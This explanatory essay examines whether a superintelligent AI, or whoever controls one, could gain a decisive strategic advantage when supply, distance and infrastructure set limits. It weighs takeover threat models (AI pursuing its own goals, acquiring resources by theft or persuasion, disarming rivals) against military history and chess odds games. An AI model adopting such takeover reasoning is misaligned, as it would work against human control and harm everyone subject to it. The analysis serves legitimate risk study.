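# Does cognitive superiority bring decisive advantage when supply, distance and infrastructure set limits?

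## The argument that a much smarter agent would quickly dominate

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some writers on AI hold that the first superintelligence, or the government or company controlling it, could quickly dominate the world because it would plan better, invent faster and persuade more people than any opponent. Military history offers some evidence on this kind of argument. Some armies with better plans, information or weapons ran out of food, fuel or shells and stopped, while others with similar advantages kept going and won. The lessons for AI depend on which step of the argument each campaign bears on.

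Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the opening post of a series on how an AI-equipped actor might take over the world, traces this argument to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine cleverer than people would also be better at designing machines, so its successors would leave humans far behind. The novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in the 1990s. By 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, was warning that an intelligence explosion could end in human extinction.

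### Decisive strategic advantage

The argument's usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's definition, a project has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other means is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The project might use that advantage to suppress its competitors and form a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. Bostrom distinguishes having the advantage from using it, since a government could hold one and decline to act on it.

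The bar for a decisive strategic advantage is high and changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the term, points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, since the dominant party perhaps has to be safe from every present and future attack.

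Pimpale finds Bostrom's definition too vague to apply and proposes a narrower one. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues to develop. On this view, whoever can do this will eventually dominate the world, even without conquering anyone at the start.

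Pimpale's definition is looser than the other in one respect and stricter in another. It requires less material power, because freezing a rival's laboratories takes fewer soldiers than governing its cities. A treaty with real enforcement could even be enough. But the condition about will excludes some cases. Pimpale's example is a pathogen that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few, which a terrorist group might count as a path to domination but a democracy could not. The same condition matters for the years when only the United States had atomic bombs, which Pimpale treats as a close historical parallel.

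### An AI acting for itself, or someone using one

Writers often fail to distinguish between an advantage held by a state or company and one held by the AI itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' published views and places these two possibilities in separate camps. In the dominance doctrine, a state or company builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it. Automated AI research turns a small lead into one that nobody can close. The leader uses that lead to develop drone swarms, missile defences, factories that need no workers, and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation. It then disarms its rivals by threat or force. In the extinction doctrine, nobody keeps control, and the AI pursues its own goals. The two camps largely agree on how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, but disagree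 about whether its makers can keep control of it. Adherents of the third camp, the replacement doctrine, expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the military order.

Supply limits depend heavily on who holds the cognitive advantage. A state already owns ports, power stations, an army and a tax system. An AI acting for itself starts with the computers it runs on, plus whatever it can buy, steal or persuade people to provide. A company falls somewhere between, with money and data centres but no army.

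The AI may benefit from being more willing than humans to take risks. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that stop humans from exploiting a decisive advantage would not restrain an artificial system. People are reluctant to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but a machine with different goals might take the bet. This affects whether an agent would try to dominate, though it does not give the agent more fuel or machine tools.

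### The four premises

Stripped down, the case for quick domination rests on four claims.

1. AI will far exceed human organisations at planning, research and persuasion.
2. It will get far more than its opponents from the same means.
3. It can quickly acquire or build the means it lacks.
4. Others cannot stop it or catch up in that time.

Premise 1 compares AI with organisations, which are harder to outperform than individuals. A general staff or a large drug company pools the knowledge of thousands of people, keeps records, and now has its own AI tools. The premise holds only if AI is much better at the whole of such an organisation's work, including decisions whose results nobody can check for months.

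Premise 2 is about conversion, or how much more a cleverer agent gets out of a given number of trucks, chips or soldiers. It requires slack in how those resources are used. A better planner can add little if an army's trucks already run full along the best available road, but a lot if half of them stand idle in the wrong depot. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group, readers of Bostrom's chapter debated a rough estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, noted that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output (10,000 times $1 billion is $10 trillion), and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another reader, diegocaleiro,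 thought the requirement too strong because the team could target a small, well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or could steal. Christiano answered that stealing only works for someone who is better at it than everyone else, and that war takes large investments in people and equipment.

The means the agent lacks could be computers, electricity, robots, weapons or human helpers, and some take longer to obtain than others. Bostrom observed that computing power scales roughly with money in the short term, because twice the funding rents twice the machines, and cloud services provide them without a wait. New factories normally take several years. Bostrom expected superintelligence to shorten that lag radically, and premise 3 depends heavily on whether he was right.

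Premise 4 sets the time limit for premise 3, where "quickly" means before rivals can notice, copy, sabotage or strike. Bostrom estimated that in six strategically important technology races of the twentieth century, the leader was between 1 and 60 months ahead of the nearest follower. He also suggested that a follower might never catch up, because it may no longer understand the leader's advances well enough to copy them. He compared this to a racing cyclist who falls too far behind the other riders to be shielded from the wind. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, holds the opposite premise, that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

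LeCun's remark comes from the Lex Fridman podcast interviews that Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analyzed in *Why They Disagree*. They used language models to break speakers' arguments into premises, then looked for points where optimists and pessimists contradict one another. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. For instance, LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence can in principle shift such disagreements, and old campaigns might inform the causal ones.

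### Where logistics comes in

Logistics means moving and supplying a force or an enterprise, including the transport, stocks and production behind them. A commander who knows exactly where to attack still cannot fire more shells than the trucks have delivered. Supply also limits a laboratory waiting for a reagent or a data centre waiting for a transformer.

The limits set by supply, distance and infrastructure have almost no bearing on premise 1, since an agent can be brilliant and badly supplied. They matter most for premise 3, which is entirely a claim about logistics, and for premise 2, because the capacity of a road or a factory caps what good planning can get out of it. They affect both sides of premise 4, because rivals also have to move and build things, so the limits slow their response as well as the attacker.

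### Fast and slow takeoff

How much time people have to react depends on the speed of *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom calls it fast if it takes hours, days or weeks, slow if it takes years or decades, and moderate in between. In a fast takeoff, the first project almost certainly completes its takeoff before the next project starts its own. In a slow one, several projects advance at the same time, and probably none gets far enough ahead to dominate.

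Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort going into improving it (*optimization power*) divided by the difficulty of improving it (*recalcitrance*). Suppose that human researchers alone double a system's ability every 18 months, and that improvement gets easier in proportion as the system gets better. Once the system contributes as much to its own improvement as the humans do, the total effort has doubled. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold gain arrives within 18 months. Bostrom offered these figures only as an illustration. He added that growth through better software could run at electronic speed, but growth that depends on building computers and manufacturing equipment would take longer.

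Pimpale thinks the timescale would be months or years at best, because today's large language models take a long time to train. That makes a decisive lead less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Where premise 1 stands in late 2026

The most widely cited measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model is likely to complete half the time. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve of model success against human time, and finds where it crosses 50%. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work alone.

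On METR's original plot, the length of task that the best models could complete, known as their time horizon, doubled every four months. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

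The trend in AI time horizons looks more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

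The models lag in judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on messy everyday tasks inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI's model and 41 times too long for Google's. A gap of 33 times is only about five doublings, which would take some 20 months at one doubling every four months if AI improved at messy work as fast as it does at benchmark tasks. But Naam's data from June to October suggest that improvement on messy work at OpenAI has been much slower.

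AI research itself also appears to be accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its central estimate, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the gain. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the company's strongest models, METR (2026) saw a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

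Premise 1 is therefore best supported for well-specified technical work, when the comparison is with individual experts. When the comparison is with whole organisations, the premise is still a forecast, though a much less remote one than it was two years ago. None of these measures covers persuasion.

### How supply entered the debate

Participants brought up supply early in these discussions, usually in passing. In the 2014 reading group, JoshuaFox offered the Spanish conquests in the Americas as a model of decisive strategic advantage, saying that a few hundred men had twice taken an empire "without resupply or reinforcement from the Old World". Others objected that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease and large numbers of local allies.

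A fuller exchange under Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, was about a thought experiment that sends the Germany of 1939 back to 1910, with some thirty years' lead in technology over its neighbours. One reader replied that Germany's ability to make war would collapse almost at once, because it had started the war without enough fuel and munitions in reserve to finish it, and the industry of 1910 could not have supplied fuel and steel in the volume or quality its forces needed. The reader thought Europe would fall as fast as the tanks arrived, but expected the tanks "to literally run out of gas".

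The same reader brought military supply into the argument about AI by recommending Martin van Creveld's *Supplying War*, a history of logistics from the seventeenth century to the Second World War. The reader's main lesson from the book was that European armies before the First World War had lived on forage and captured equipment. By 1914, guns and railway gauges differed so much between countries that an invader could no longer simply use what it captured. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes has since discussed with others the supply chains an AI would need for itself.

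The answer in the thread was that Germany would conquer western Europe before its economy failed, then rely on the industry it captured there. If that didn't work, it would reorganise for a year or two and then conquer the world. Both sides assumed Germany had the technological lead, but they disagreed about whether captured factories could start supplying it before its fuel ran out.

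## What cognitive superiority is, and how much material weakness it can offset

Cognitive superiority means being better than an opponent at planning, inferring, inventing and persuading, given the same information and material means. This condition matters because the cleverer side often has other advantages too. It may have better information, such as the enemy's orders, which would also help a general of ordinary ability. It may have better technology, which someone had to invent but a less inventive side can buy or capture. It may also have better organisation, meaning the training, habits and communications that thousands of people need to carry out a decision. Luuk, writing about AI, separates intelligence, knowledge and control in much the same way.

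These advantages strengthen one another. People who reason well break codes, which gives their commanders information. Clever engineers build better radios, which help an organisation act faster. Few battles therefore show the effect of cognitive superiority alone. Two that people often cite as evidence of the power or weakness of "intelligence" mainly show the effect of information.

### Foreknowledge at Crete and Midway

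About a week before German paratroops attacked Crete in May 1941, London sent the island's commander, the New Zealand general Bernard Freyberg, an outline of the German plan. British codebreakers had drawn it from German air force messages, and it named the airfields the Germans wanted. Freyberg had roughly 40,000 men against about 22,000 attackers. On the first day the paratroops suffered heavy losses and took no airfield. That night the battalion commander at Maleme, who had lost touch with his forward companies, pulled back from the hill overlooking the runway. The Germans occupied the hill in the morning and began flying in mountain troops, and by 1 June they held the island.

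The defenders of Crete had better information than the Germans, but there is little sign that their judgment was better. They were short of radios, transport and artillery, and the last British fighters had left the day before the attack. Better thinking could not have fixed those shortages within a week. But Freyberg, their commander, also expected a larger landing from the sea than the Germans intended, and kept troops watching the beaches. That was a mistake of inference, and a better mind with the same decrypts might have put those troops at Maleme.

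Decrypts achieved much more in the Pacific a year later. US Navy codebreakers in Hawaii worked out that Japan would attack the island of Midway next, and roughly when. Admiral Chester Nimitz recalled two aircraft carriers from the South Pacific, and the Pearl Harbor shipyard patched up a third in three days. Japan had more carriers and better planes, as Fulford (2003) points out in *Reviving the old one-man spy game*, and codebreaking helped to offset this. In the battle, three American carriers and Midway's own aircraft met four Japanese carriers. American dive-bombers wrecked three in about five minutes and hit the fourth that afternoon.

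Codebreaking helped the Americans at Midway by changing the ratio of forces where the fleets met. They still needed carriers to recall and a shipyard that could repair one of them. Luck also helped, since one group of dive-bombers found the Japanese fleet by following a lone destroyer.

The military historian John Keegan used both Crete and Midway in his 2003 book *Intelligence in War*, where "intelligence" means information about the enemy, not brainpower. Keegan argued that good intelligence helps but rarely decides who wins, because "war is ultimately about doing, not thinking". Cloggie's reader review of the book lists the five stages Keegan thought information must pass through to affect a battle: acquisition, delivery, acceptance, interpretation and implementation. At Crete, acquisition and delivery went well, but implementation went badly. The historian Raymond Carr, in his own review,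 reports that Keegan credited the German victory on Crete to the soldiers' "almost mindless courage". Carr adds that either side could have won at Midway, and that American power would eventually have won the Pacific war regardless. The Christian Science Monitor's *007 is cool, but overrated* presents Midway as a rather good illustration of Keegan's point, even though an intelligence coup brought the battle about.

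Reviewers who knew the intelligence world were less impressed. In a review also titled *Intelligence in War*, Michael Warner doubted that anyone held the view Keegan was arguing against. In 1991 David Kahn, the leading historian of codebreaking, had already called intelligence a secondary factor in war, and Warner could think of no working historian of the subject who disagreed. Warner also noted that Keegan leaves out strategic intelligence, which helps national leaders understand foreign powers in peace as well as war.

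A review from the Hoover Institution argues that Keegan's own cases support the opposite conclusion. In the Shenandoah Valley in 1862, the Confederate general Stonewall Jackson eluded and stalled a much stronger Union force for as long as he knew the ground better than his opponents, and lost the battle when he no longer had that advantage. Keegan took this as proof that force wins in the end, while the reviewer took it as proof that knowledge had been holding off a superior force. The reviewer also objects to Keegan's method, because anyone who breaks a battle into enough causes will find that none was the most important.

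The reviewer's argument about Jackson is more convincing. Keegan showed only that foreknowledge is not sufficient for victory, which leaves open how much force a given amount of knowledge can replace. But the word "temporarily" matters, because a temporary edge is worth a great deal to an agent that can use the time to acquire ships, factories or allies, and little to one that can't.

### Lanchester's laws

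In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed equations for how much individual effectiveness can offset smaller numbers in combat. Let $A$ and $B$ be the number of fighters on each side. Let $a$ be the rate at which one fighter on side A puts enemies out of action, and $b$ the same rate for side B.

The *square law* describes a fight in which everyone can aim at any enemy. Each side then loses people at a rate that depends on how many opponents are shooting:

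$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA$$

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that $aA^2 - bB^2$ stays constant throughout the fight. Side A wins if $aA^2$ is greater than $bB^2$ at the start, so a side's fighting strength is proportional to its effectiveness and to the square of its numbers.

The *linear law* describes a series of duels, as in a narrow pass where only equal numbers can fight at a time. It also describes both sides firing blindly into an area, where a bigger force has more guns but also presents more targets. In both cases $aA - bB$ stays constant, so numbers and effectiveness count equally.

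Suppose 1,000 soldiers face 3,000. Under the linear law they fight to a draw if $1{,}000a = 3{,}000b$, so each of the 1,000 has to be three times as effective as an opponent. Under the square law a draw requires $1{,}000^2a = 3{,}000^2b$, so each has to be nine times as effective. At odds of ten to one, each has to be 10 times as effective under the linear law and 100 times under the square law. If the 1,000 are only three times as effective under the square law, they are annihilated, and the larger force still has about 2,450 of its 3,000 soldiers.

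The same equations show why planning and information can be so valuable. If a commander can arrange for the 1,000 to meet the enemy as three separate groups of 1,000, one after another, each fight uses up the same amount of $aA^2$. The 1,000 then need to be only three times as effective as the enemy, instead of nine, even under the square law. Nimitz did something similar at Midway, where much of the Japanese navy was too far away to take part.

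*The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (Dupuy Institute, 2018) describes an early success for Lanchester's laws, in which J. H. Engel found a reasonable match between computed and actual American casualties in the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima. That battle suits the equations unusually well because the Japanese garrison could neither retreat nor receive reinforcements. The same piece mentions a study of Korean War battles that predicted casualties to within 1 to 13 percent, but only after its simulated units had to follow the real units' tactics.

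Most later tests gave Lanchester's laws little support. Hartley and Helmbold (1995) found that the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War didn't fit a single square-law battle. It did fit a series of three, with a new one starting every six or seven days, but a model in which each side lost a constant number of people per day fitted just as well. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) used detailed daily data on two of the largest battles of the Second World War. No basic Lanchester law fitted particularly well, and with suitable coefficients they all gave about the same result. *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice* (Johnson, 1990) reached a similar conclusion about the earlier tests.

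In *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), Dupuy Institute director Christopher Lawrence counts nine times since 1975 that the equations were tested against historical data. None of the tests established the square law, and none really established the linear law either. Lawrence has an interest in this result because the institute promotes a competing method, and he says all nine tests used data the institute had compiled. But independent researchers ran eight of them, and Lanchester himself did not think the square law applied to ground combat.

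The figures of three and nine show how the disadvantage of being outnumbered changes with the kind of fight, which a planner may be able to choose. They are not measurements, and they leave out supply, as if every soldier could keep shooting at the same rate until the battle ended.

### Dupuy's estimates of German effectiveness

Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel and historian, tried to measure from battle records how much material weakness a better army could offset. His *Quantified Judgment Model* added up scores for each side's weapons and adjusted them for terrain, posture, weather and other conditions to predict the ratio of combat power. Dupuy then scored the actual outcome, using casualties, ground gained and how far each side had accomplished its mission. When one army kept doing better than the model predicted, he attributed the difference to its *combat effectiveness value*,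 or CEV.

The blog Military Analysis (2010) quotes Dupuy's averages for the two world wars. The Germans had a combat effectiveness value of about 1.2 against the Western Allies and 2.5 against the Russians, so 100 Germans in combat units were worth about 120 British or American soldiers, or 250 Russians. Dupuy found this advantage whether the Germans were attacking or defending, winning or losing.

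A simpler method compares only the casualties each side inflicts, allowing for the circumstances. Using this method, the Dupuy Institute's *Measuring Human Factors based upon Casualty Effectiveness* (2019) found that the gap between Israeli and Arab armies from 1956 to 1973 was about as wide as the gap between the Germans and Soviets in 1943. These figures are relative, so they cannot be used to judge whether the German army of 1943 was better or worse than the Israeli army of 1967.

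A CEV is whatever is left after the model has accounted for everything its author included. If the model overrates American artillery, it therefore underrates American soldiers. The scores for mission accomplishment also depend on someone's opinion of how well a division did. The historian Niklas Zetterling criticised those scores in an exchange that the Dupuy Institute published, and the institute's own writer shared his objection but had no good replacement. The writer also wanted to add a logistics module, partly because the German and American armies used ammunition at such different rates. Without one, the CEV may include some differences in supply, even though it is supposed to measure human quality.

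John Sloan Brown, an American officer and historian, complained in the 1980s that Dupuy's sample set elite German divisions against ordinary American ones. *Models, Data, and War*, a 1980 report to Congress on defence modelling in general by GAO, the US government's auditor, warned that decision-makers need to know whether a calculation rests on scientific fact or on "quantified judgment".

Most of this criticism concerns the exact size of the German advantage, and the advantage over the Soviets is too large for reasonable corrections to remove easily. Taken at face value, a CEV of 2.5 means that an army could match an enemy with two and a half times as many troops. A Soviet commander who gathered three times as many troops as the Germans at the chosen point would still have been stronger there. Dupuy's figures also include training, cohesion and experience, so the part that came from better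 thinking alone must have been smaller.

### Biddle on how armies use their forces

The political scientist Stephen Biddle gives skill a much larger role. In *Military Power* (2004), he argues that the outcome of modern land battles depends mainly on *force employment*, the way an army uses the soldiers and weapons it has. By 1918, firepower had become too lethal for troops to move in the open. The armies that coped learned to use cover and concealment, spread out, move in small groups while others fired to suppress the enemy, and defend in depth with reserves behind the front. Biddle calls these methods the *modern system*. Armies that master it can survive against very advanced weapons, which have their full effect only on armies that have not.

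Biddle supports this with statistics and case studies. Measures of size, such as population or troop numbers, predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than chance. One of his cases is Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when the British attacked near Caen with more than a thousand tanks after a huge aerial bombardment. They outnumbered the Germans and controlled the air, but they advanced in a dense mass against a deep defence and stopped after a few miles.

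His best-known evidence comes from the battle of 73 Easting, named after a map line. On 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm in the Iraqi desert, troops of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment ran into a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard and destroyed dozens of its tanks and other armoured vehicles, with very few losses of their own. The obvious explanation is that American tanks had thermal sights that worked through blowing sand, and Iraqi tanks did not.

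Biddle thought this explanation incomplete. The Iraqis had made elementary mistakes. They had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them deep into the ground. The sand could not stop a tank round, and it showed the Americans where to aim. The Iraqis had also failed to post observers far enough forward to give warning. The US military had reconstructed the battle in a computer simulation, vehicle by vehicle, so Biddle could change one thing at a time. When the simulated Iraqis avoided these mistakes, American losses rose sharply even though the Americans kept all their technology. Biddle also noted that US Marines elsewhere in the war, some of them in much older tanks, had suffered similarly light losses. He concluded that the technology had been so devastating because the Americans were using it against an enemy who made these mistakes.

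The Hoover Institution's reviewer credited the victory in the same war to information technology. Iraq had recently fought Iran to a stalemate, and the reviewer thought the most important difference between the Iranian and American forces was the American use of such technology. The reviewer added that the chance of one tank destroying another with a single shot had risen from at most 20 percent to about 90 percent in fifty years. Biddle's account is compatible with those figures, because an accurate gun is no use against a tank that the gunner can't find. But the evidence from 73 Easting comes from a simulation of one short engagement, and other wars might not show the same interaction.

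Biddle's modern system is closer to organisation than to cognitive superiority. It has been in field manuals for a century, so any competent officer can understand it. But few armies can carry it out, because it takes long training and junior leaders trusted to act alone, and some governments fear such officers more than they fear invasion. A brilliant planner attached to the Iraqi army in February 1991 could have told the crews to dig deeper, and that alone might have increased American losses considerably. But teaching the crews to manoeuvre under fire would have taken months or years.

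In one respect, this supports premise 2, the claim that AI will get far more than its opponents from the same means. Two armies with similar equipment can differ enormously in how well they use it, so a better planner would have a lot of room to improve results. It is less clear how quickly the planner could do so when improvement depends on changing the habits of thousands of people. An AI commanding machines might avoid that delay, since it could copy a trained controller to every vehicle at once, but it would first need the vehicles.

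### Chess with missing pieces

In chess, unlike in war, a contest with an exact handicap can be repeated thousands of times. The stronger player gives *odds* by starting without a piece. Engines have long been far better than the best humans, so odds games against humans can test how much material an engine can give up and still win.

For *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess* (2023), the blogger titotal played Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, with some of the engine's pieces removed. titotal estimated their own Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, at about 1,100, the level of a casual player. When Stockfish had no queen, titotal lost only one game in ten by avoiding blunders and trading pieces at every opportunity. titotal won about half the games when Stockfish was missing both bishops, but only 2 percent when it was missing a rook. titotal estimated the chance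 of winning an even game at around one in a million.

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent for testing whether material advantage can defeat superior intelligence. It picks moves on the assumption that the other player will reply perfectly, so it never sets a trap that a perfect player would see. One commenter compared it to an AI that doesn't send a dangerous design to a laboratory, because it assumes the staff are as clever as it is and will see what the design is for. Human grandmasters who give odds instead complicate the position, refuse trades and wait for mistakes.

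The commenters were right. The results changed completely when developers trained versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces against strong but fallible humans. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who tunes these bots and runs them on his home computers, has published many of the scores. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best speed players in the world. In the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), Kaufman and others discussed a slower match. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) covers an event at full classical length, with prize money to motivate the players. The newest results are in *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026), which covers a public challenge on a chess website.

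| Leela starts without | Time for each human player | Opponent | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world | Leela won 8.5–0.5 | Blass |
| Knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Hikaru Nakamura | Leela won 14–2 | Kaufman |
| Knight | Classical | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | Leela lost 3.5–4.5 | Blass |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | Leela won 9.5–4.5 | Kaufman |
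| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | Leela Chess Zero |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players with an average rating of 2,166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen, while the human gives up a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | Leela lost 14–20 | Leela Chess Zero |
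| Queen | 1 minute | Players with one-minute ratings above 3,000 on Lichess | 338 wins, 50 draws, 58 losses | Blass |

Xiong was the only player to win the prize in the queen-for-knight challenge. Several other grandmasters tried, but none came close to an even score.

Time matters almost as much as material. Leela usually spends only a second or two on each move, however long the human has. Naphth (2025) reports in *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* that the operators limited it to 20,000 positions per move in that match, then raised the limit to 30,000 after the first day. A slower game therefore mostly gives the human more time to think. Kaufman estimates that, at rook odds, strong humans play about 600 rating points better in classical chess than in blitz. At classical speed, he estimates that a human would break even with a rating of about 2,400 (international master) at rook odds and about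 2,600 (strong grandmaster) at knight odds. At queen odds, an extra minute or one more second per move is enough for the best humans to come out ahead. Outside chess, too, a faster thinker may gain most when its opponents have to respond quickly.

The humans in Jerusalem had to play extremely well to win with an extra rook. Nobody won a game with an accuracy score below 97 percent, and some players lost with scores above 90. Leela kept the position complicated and gradually reduced its deficit, so that one serious error could lose the human the game.

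Yet these handicaps are small compared with Lanchester's example. By the usual point values, a player without a rook has 34 points of material against 39, and a player without a queen has 30 against 39. Kaufman thinks these values misjudge the opening, but whichever values are used, nobody has shown an engine beating masters who have three times its material. In chess, then, an enormous advantage in skill offsets a moderate disadvantage in material, and offsets less of it when the less skilled player has time to think.

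The chess evidence does not carry over to war, and some differences between the two make chess understate what a clever agent could do. The rules forbid a player to recruit allies, steal the opponent's pieces, hide until stronger or make a deal, and commenters on titotal's post noted that a weak but intelligent agent would probably start with those things. Players also take turns, so an AI that thinks a thousand times faster still gets only one move for each of its opponent's. Finally, chess is a small game in which perfect play probably leads to a draw, and beyond some level extra intelligence may add nothing, as in noughts and crosses.

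Other differences suggest that cognitive superiority helps less in war than in chess. Both chess players see the whole board and know exactly what every piece can do. A general has neither advantage, and one commenter compared the problem to forecasting the weather a year ahead, where a much better mind gains almost nothing without impossibly precise data. Chess also allows almost unlimited practice. By December 2025 the Leela odds bots had played more than a million games, almost all against opponents who could lose and come back the next day. No agent can rehearse a war against real human armies even once without consequences. Finally, chess pieces need no supplies, so they don't weaken with distance or over a long game.

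## Distance and the food an army can carry

Before the railways, almost everything that could carry an army's food, including soldiers, porters, mules and wagon horses, ate part of the load every day. Boats were the exception, but they needed a coast or a river going the right way. Bret Devereaux, a historian of ancient armies who writes the blog ACOUP, sets out the figures in *Logistics, How Did They Do It, Part I*.

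A soldier ate about 1.36 kg of food a day. In one modern reconstruction, a Roman soldier marched with about 55 kg, of which 43 kg was weapons, armour and tools, leaving room for roughly ten days' food. A mule carried about 130 kg. If it could graze, it ate 2.25 kg of barley a day and would finish its own load in 57 days, or in about 20 days if it couldn't. A big two-horse wagon held at most 1,000 kg, and its horses and driver ate about 10 kg a day with grazing and twice that without.

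### How long the food lasts

Endurance, meaning how long a force can operate on what it carries with it, is a simple division:

$$\text{endurance} = \frac{\text{food carried}}{\text{food eaten per day}}$$

Suppose 30 soldiers each carry ten days' food. Together they have 408 kg and eat 40.8 kg a day. Each wagon adds 1,000 kg to the food carried and 10 kg to the food eaten, so with $n$ wagons the endurance in days is

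$$T = \frac{408 + 1000n}{40.8 + 10n}$$

| Wagons | Food at the start (kg) | Eaten per day (kg) | Endurance (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 408 | 40.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 1,408 | 50.8 | 28 |
| 6 | 6,408 | 100.8 | 64 |
| 30 | 30,408 | 340.8 | 89 |

The first wagon adds 18 days to the army's endurance, while the last 24 wagons together add only about 25. The army's endurance never reaches 100 days, because a wagon's own horses and driver would eat its whole load in that time even if there were no soldiers to feed.

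The practical limit for real armies was lower, at about a month and a half according to ACOUP, because horses need rest days and wagons break down. An army that has to carry food for the return journey can go only half as far. At 12 miles a day, 64 days' food would take the 30 soldiers about 770 miles one way, or 380 miles each way if they had to return.

More wagons also slow an army, because they need good roads and take up a lot of space on them. After the battle of Gettysburg in 1863, the retreating Confederates' wagon train was seventeen miles long. Beyond some point, an extra wagon adds days of food but reduces the distance the army can cover.

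Even a lean army needed a lot of food. ACOUP's example is a Roman force of 19,200 soldiers, with 4,000 servants and other non-combatants and nearly 10,000 mules and horses. Together they ate about 62 tonnes a day, and the animals ate more than half of that.

The 100-day ceiling assumes that every team stays with the army to the end. One commenter on the post suggested getting rid of the teams as their wagons emptied. If the six teams in the example left one at a time and needed no food for the trip home, the soldiers' food would last about 94 days instead of 64. Real teams would need that food. Another commenter added that enemy cavalry could burn unescorted wagons, and that the army would want the wagons to carry any food it captured.

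Maximum Effort's *The Tyranny of the Wagon Equation* works out how far a relay of donkeys could stretch the limit. The donkeys set out together, and whenever they have eaten one donkey's load between them, one shares out what it still carries and drops out. Leaving aside the food to be delivered, $n$ donkeys can then reach

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$$

times as far as one donkey could walk on its own load. This sum has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly. Four donkeys get about twice as far as one, and it takes 31 to get four times as far. The post compares this schedule with a simpler one in which donkeys pair off and half of them drop out at each stage. At eight times the range of a single donkey, the better schedule needs only about a fifteenth as many animals. That is a big saving from planning alone, yet it still takes well over a thousand donkeys for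 each one that arrives.

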